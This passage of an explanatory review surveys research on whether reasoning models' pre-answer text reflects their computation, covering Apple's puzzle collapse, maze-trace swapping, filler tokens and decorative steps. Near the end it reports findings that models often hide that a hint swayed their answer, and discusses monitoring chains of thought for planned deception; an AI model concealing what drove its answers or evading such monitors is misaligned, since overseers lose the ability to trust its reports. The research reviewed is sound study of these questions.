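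Marcus admits that many people would also fail with eight disks, and calls this a weakness in Apple's argument. He replies that people built computers to do long, tedious calculations without error, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should combine that reliability with human adaptability. Iman Mirzadeh, one of Apple's two lead authors, told Marcus that the argument rests on what the researchers saw in the intermediate tokens and on the models' failure to benefit from being given the algorithm, not on holding machines to a higher standard than people. These findings, Mirzadeh said, suggest that "their process is not logical and intelligent".

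Chan rejects the choice between true reasoning and memorisation. People catch a ball using learned shortcuts rather than by solving equations, and he thinks generalisation can grow out of memory. A learner starts with single examples, moves on to shallow rules of thumb, and ends with broader ones. On this view, the important question is how well a model's rules of thumb work on problems people care about, and four puzzles provide little evidence about that. He thinks the models failed to benefit from being given the algorithm because they already knew it, and the hard part is carrying out hundreds of steps by hand. He adds that a claim about fundamental limits needs either a mathematical proof or a strong empirical trend, together with a reason to think that further research will not remove the limit.

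Apple offers no such reason, so Chan has the stronger argument about "fundamental barriers". His reply is much weaker against Marcus's complaint about reliability, which holds whatever caused the collapse. Apple's results cannot confirm Marcus's explanation of the collapse, because without examining the training data, nobody can tell whether eight disks lie outside it in any sense that six do not. Marcus has also given the models credit. When they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, he and Ernest Davis wrote in 2025 that even very successful mathematicians might list such a feat on their CVs all their lives, as Quanta Magazine recalled.

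### Later tests of the collapse

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tried to separate planning from execution. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one or more words each turn and asked for a running total, so the models had nothing to plan. Qwen3-32B, answering without intermediate tokens, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns.

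The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones the model made. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The effect may therefore explain why ordinary models get worse on long tasks, but it does not obviously explain the failures of the reasoning models Apple tested.

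The researchers then measured how many steps a model could carry out in a single answer and still be right at least 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and OpenAI's GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps, which is accurate enough to finish a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi about 90% of the time. But adding numbers is easier than tracking disks, and a model can add them in any order, so this estimate may not hold for the puzzle.

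Sinha and colleagues conclude that Apple mistook failures of execution for failures of reasoning. That distinction is partly a matter of wording, because their own definition of a reasoning task includes both planning the steps and executing them. Their explanation fits the Tower of Hanoi, where models start correctly and go wrong later, but it fits River Crossing less well because there the model has to find the plan.

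Splitting up the task gave mixed results. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, with each prompt continuing from where the last one ended. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Each answer was short, so this is further evidence that the token limit doesn't explain the failures. Compounding errors still could, because every move had to be right. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, mostly because they got stuck in endless loops of legal moves.

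Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model. Each call gave the model a fixed strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position. A program collected several answers for each step, threw out any that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other.

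Voting works well here because independent errors seldom agree. Suppose a single answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. If an answer is accepted once it leads by k votes, it is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With one error in a thousand and k = 3, a step goes wrong about once in a billion, and a million-step solution succeeds 99.9% of the time. Without voting, its chance of success would be practically zero.

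In the experiment, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, even though very few of the positions in a 20-disk puzzle can have appeared in training data. This is evidence against the idea that models collapse on larger towers because they are unfamiliar, and it suggests that the models instead struggle to sustain a long procedure in one go. But the researchers had supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and ordinary software passed each position on and counted the votes, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model can organise such a procedure by itself.

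OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, who blames a training quirk for Apple's results, told Quanta Magazine that models "starting with GPT-5.5" no longer have the problem. He gave no figures in the article, and the tests described here can't confirm his claim because they used older models. GPT-5's large lead over its rivals on the running-total task makes a big improvement plausible. River Crossing with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat would be a more telling test, because those puzzles have short solutions and a model can't solve them just by making fewer mistakes.

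## Whether the text a model writes before answering is its reasoning (2024 to 2026)

Apple's researchers treated the text a model writes before answering as evidence of how the model worked. Subbarao Kambhampati thinks nobody is yet justified in reading it that way. His group has tested reasoning models on planning since the week o1 came out, and has grown more sceptical of them even as their scores have risen.

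### o1 and the disguised blocks

In September 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati) reported that o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 Blocks World problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6%.

The researchers then disguised the same problems by changing the wording while keeping the rules. A block that sits on another is now said to "crave" it, and the moves have names such as "feast" and "succumb". No ordinary model solved as many as 5% of these problems, while o1-preview solved 52.8%. In case the disguised version was also in the training data, they replaced the words with random strings, and o1-preview solved 37.3%.

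A system that applied the rules regardless of the names would do about equally well on all three versions, and o1-preview plainly did not. But it did better on random strings than the ordinary models, which solved almost none of those problems, as a system that could only retrieve familiar solutions should. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore called the earlier models "approximate retrievers" and o1 an "approximate reasoner".

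o1-preview also struggled with size, nine months before Apple reported its collapse. On 110 undisguised problems that needed at least 20 moves, it solved 23.6%. When the goal was impossible, it recognised this in 27% of cases and wrote out a full plan anyway in 54%. The early version seemed to have a cap on its intermediate tokens, which may have lowered these scores. OpenAI hid the tokens themselves, so the tests could say nothing about them.

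### The case against "thinking"

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) begin by saying what the word "thinking" suggests about the text a model writes before answering. It suggests that a reader can follow the text to see how the model reached its answer, that sound steps and correct answers go together, and that a longer text means more effort on a harder problem. Many researchers make the first assumption. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

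They then argue that nothing in the usual training makes these assumptions true. Reinforcement learning typically rewards only the final answer, so a muddled derivation that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training gives models an incentive to produce faithful text.

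Sounding human does not show that the text is the model's reasoning. DeepSeek drew attention to an "aha moment" in R1's output, as if the model had had a sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that models learn from human writing and would pick up such phrases in any case. They add that an "aha" cannot reflect a change in the model's internal state, because the only difference from one run to the next is one extra token. This second argument goes too far, because a model computes internal activations at every token and later tokens can draw on them. Something may well have changed inside the model before the word appeared.

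Kambhampati and colleagues expect some of the harm to fall on users. In an experiment by their group, people who could not check an answer themselves accepted more wrong answers when they also saw the intermediate tokens or a summary of them. Making the text readable can also reduce a model's accuracy. DeepSeek's first version of R1 mixed English and Chinese, and the extra training that fixed this made it less accurate. Many safety researchers hope to monitor intermediate tokens for signs of dangerous behaviour. Kambhampati and colleagues warn against this and would rather have an outside program or person check the answer.

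Kambhampati and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They accept that intermediate tokens improve accuracy and that the text may sometimes make sense, but say that it need not, and that any sense a reader finds may be a by-product of human writing in the training data. This is a good reason not to trust an answer merely because the steps before it look plausible, but a much weaker reason to think that no reasoning took place. *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces*, a blog post that sides with them, points out that people also misreport how they think, and few would conclude from this that people cannot reason.

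### Mazes and borrowed steps

R1 writes pages of English that no program can reliably check. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models, of about 380 million parameters, to write steps that a program could check. The models had to find a path through a 30-by-30-cell maze. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of a search through it, and the resulting path.

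The records came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. It scores each cell by the number of steps from the start plus an estimate of the steps left to the goal. It then explores the cell with the lowest score and adds that cell's open neighbours to the list, until it reaches the goal. Each record has one line for every cell added or explored. A checker replayed the model's own records and accepted one as valid only if every line obeyed these rules and the record led to the path the model gave.

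On new mazes of the kind used in training, the model found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those correct answers followed a valid record. For a model trained on more open, cave-like mazes, the figures were 56.2% and 81.1%. Correct answers followed a valid record less often on longer problems. In a run with fewer training mazes, 87.9% of correct answers did so at the lengths seen in training, but only 51.8% did when A* needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

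The models did reach correct answers after invalid steps, but the test is strict. A record of that length has roughly 850 lines, and one wrong line makes the whole record invalid. If each line were right 99.92% of the time, about half of the records would be invalid. An error made while exploring a dead end need not affect the path at all. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes validity (whether the steps are sound) from faithfulness (whether the model relied on them). The checker measured only validity, and a model can rely on an unsound step or ignore a sound one.

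The researchers then shuffled the training records so that each maze had its own correct path but the search record of an unrelated maze. The table gives the share of correct paths for models trained on mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm and tested on three kinds of maze. It also includes a later test on Qwen3-8B, a larger model already trained on ordinary text.

| Correct paths (%) | Wilson mazes | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
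|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, trained on paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Small model, correct records | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Small model, swapped records | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on paths only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct records | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped records | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

The small models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record, yet they did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and far better than those trained on paths alone. When the training mazes were cave-like, the model trained on swapped records scored 89.1%, against 56.2% for the one trained on correct records. Accuracy dipped when only some of the records were swapped, and Valmeekam and colleagues infer from this that a consistent format matters more than correct content.

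Reinforcement learning raised the cave-trained model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid record of steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the Wilson-trained model, both figures rose, though validity rose only slightly. The length of the text was also an unreliable sign of effort. It tracked the amount of work A* needed on familiar mazes (a rank correlation of 0.98) but not on unfamiliar ones (0.02). On 100 grids with no maze in them, the model found a path in five and often wrote until it reached its length limit. Apple's researchers had taken falling token counts as a sign of limited thinking, and these results are a reason to be wary of that interpretation.

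It is doubtful how much of this carries over to frontier models, mainly because of the Qwen3-8B results. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these as largely consistent with the small models' results, because training on swapped records took Qwen3-8B from almost no correct paths to 98%. But training on paths alone did slightly better. Swapped records gave Qwen3-8B no benefit over paths alone on any of the three kinds of maze, while correct records gave it a gain of 21 points on the mazes with long corridors. On those mazes and the Wilson mazes, every correct answer followed a valid record.

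The swap shows that a model can learn to benefit from text unrelated to its problem, but it doesn't follow that a model trained on relevant text ignores that text. To test that, researchers have to alter the text and see whether the answer changes.

### Dots and decorative steps

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) of New York University replaced the text before the answer with a row of meaningless dots. They trained a very small model (34 million parameters) on a puzzle called 3SUM, in which it must decide whether any three short digit strings in a list add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The model did poorly on long lists when it answered at once, but reached 100% accuracy with the dots.

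The dots help because the model computes something at each one. At one dot it can add the first and second strings, at another the first and third, and at the end it can check all the results for a match. The model had to learn this from examples that mixed dots with written-out sums of this kind. It did not learn to use the dots when the steps in the written examples depended on earlier results, as steps in human working usually do.

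Commercial models from 2023 gained nothing from such filler, but newer models gain a little. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested models on recalling two numerical facts and adding them. The accuracy of Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, rose from 27.3% to 35.6% when the prompt included 50 meaningless counting tokens, and DeepSeek V3's rose from 21.1% to 24.1% with 50 dots. Large models can therefore do some useful work that their text does not show, though these gains are small compared with those that written steps usually bring.

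Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested the steps that open reasoning models actually write. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how far the probability of its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two shifts:

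score = ½ (|shift with earlier steps intact| + |shift with earlier steps altered|)

They call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that changing it moves the probability by at most half a percentage point. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps written by Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi K2.6's and nearly 30% of those by Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. In some of these steps, the model appeared to check its own work. Deleting the lower-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring ones quickly reduced it.

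These percentages probably overstate how much of the text has no effect on the answer. The model has to answer right after the step being tested. Early in a long solution it would probably fail either way, so an early step can score near zero even if later steps build on it. Zhao and colleagues did find that later steps score higher on average. The deletion test has a similar weakness, because the remaining steps may already contain the results of the deleted ones. A better test was to train a model on the shortened texts and let it write its own. Nemotron3-Nano-30B then used 488 tokens per problem instead of 732, a cut of one third (66% according to the abstract), and still got 88% right. This is solid evidence that a good deal of the text was unnecessary.

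### When the steps have to be there

Dots cannot replace written steps on every problem. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Extra dots let it do more calculations side by side, but not a longer chain of them, because a dot does not carry a result back to the first layer as a written intermediate step does. Pfau and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a model with only dots cannot solve some problems that a model with enough written steps can, such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected. Mazes are a problem of this type, but the proofs concern networks that grow without limit, so they do not rule out a model solving a 30-by-30 maze without meaningful steps.

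If this is right, the content of the text should matter more when a problem needs more steps in sequence. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) repeated the swapping experiment on school mathematics, using steps that a program could verify. As the number of operations grew, the model trained on swapped steps fell far behind the models trained on correct ones. This is the most direct reply so far to the maze results, and suggests that they depended on a task the models could largely solve internally.

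The same consideration limits what researchers can conclude from tests with hints. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) found that when a hint changed a model's answer, often fewer than 20% of the model's texts mentioned using it. A LessWrong comment on the paper objects that following a hint takes so little work that a model can do it without writing anything down. The commenter is more hopeful about monitoring harder tasks, such as planning a deception over many steps, where the model would have to use the text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that a text can leave something out without misdescribing it, since a computation spread across a whole network may have no complete account in words.

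The objection is valid but limited, because a user still wants to know when a hint has swayed an answer, however easy the hint was to follow. The text could also be indispensable to the model and still mislead anyone who reads it as English. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes that intermediate tokens store the state of a computation between one run of the model and the next, much as a program stores values in memory. This proposal fits the evidence better than treating the text as a transcript of thought or dismissing it as noise.

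### Approximate retrieval and new proofs

Kambhampati hypothesizes that intermediate tokens help a model in the way that mumbling words helps people jog their memory. He thinks the tokens matter only because they make the right continuation more likely, and that the model then combines pieces that resemble solutions from its training. In 2024, his group used the term "approximate retrieval" only for ordinary models, but he now applies it to reasoning models too. He told Quanta Magazine that what reasoning models do lies between pattern matching and reasoning, and closer to pattern matching.

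His group writes this as an inequality. For a task T, there may be some additional text PA (for "prompt augmentation") such that

P(the model solves T, given T + PA) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

On this view, reasoning models have learned to produce a PA that helps with each task, whether or not a human can make sense of it. The inequality is surely true, but it would also be true if PA were a flawless proof, so it can't be used to tell retrieval from reasoning.

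Kambhampati explains the collapse Apple reported by a limit on how many steps training lets a model follow. He calls this limit the model's "inference horizon" and thinks Apple's puzzles exposed it. He attributes newer models' progress to more training examples and better reward signals, and says that most of the time they probably have not learned the algorithm. But the horizon varies from task to task, and he offers no way to calculate it before a model fails, so for now the term mostly describes the collapse rather than explaining it.

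New mathematics is a harder test for the hypothesis. The open problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026 was the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

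No model can have retrieved these proofs, because nobody had written them. This rules out the simplest version of the retrieval hypothesis but not Kambhampati's, in which a model can combine familiar pieces in new ways. But human mathematicians also build new proofs from known techniques, so the more a model can achieve by combining pieces correctly over a long argument, the less "retrieval" explains. In the weaker sense of reasoning, correctly solving new problems, these proofs are a very clear success.

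The unit distance proof is better evidence than the Riemann proof of what a model can do alone. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the model relied on its own chain of thought, without Lean. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the search for the Riemann proof himself, starting with a simpler setting, and Claude supplied a key idea towards the end. Lean also rejects any step that does not follow, so a model that writes in it can make many mistakes on the way to a correct proof.

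Neither proof shows that the text a model writes before answering describes its computation, because a checker establishes only that an argument is valid, not how it was produced. The Riemann proof is also unreadable. Alpöge's attempt at a version for humans passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

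Bubeck believes that the model "is reasoning like a human would", and finds it more useful to discuss what models can do than what might be wrong with how they do it. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts that reasoning models do better than ordinary ones, but says that the text they write may not reflect how they reach their answers and that much of it can be removed. She compares them to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which scientists use without knowing what associations it relies on. That may be enough when someone can check the result, but otherwise she wants "the right answer for the right reason", because the user has no other basis for trusting it.

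Outsiders cannot settle whether the text that the strongest models write before answering is their reasoning, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic withhold the raw intermediate tokens of their commercial reasoning models. Tests like those of Zhao and colleagues therefore have to use open models. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a "rewritten summary" that two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model, although Bubeck told Quanta that the company had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it. Mathematicians can use the summary to follow the argument, but not to check whether the original text was sound or whether the model used that text.
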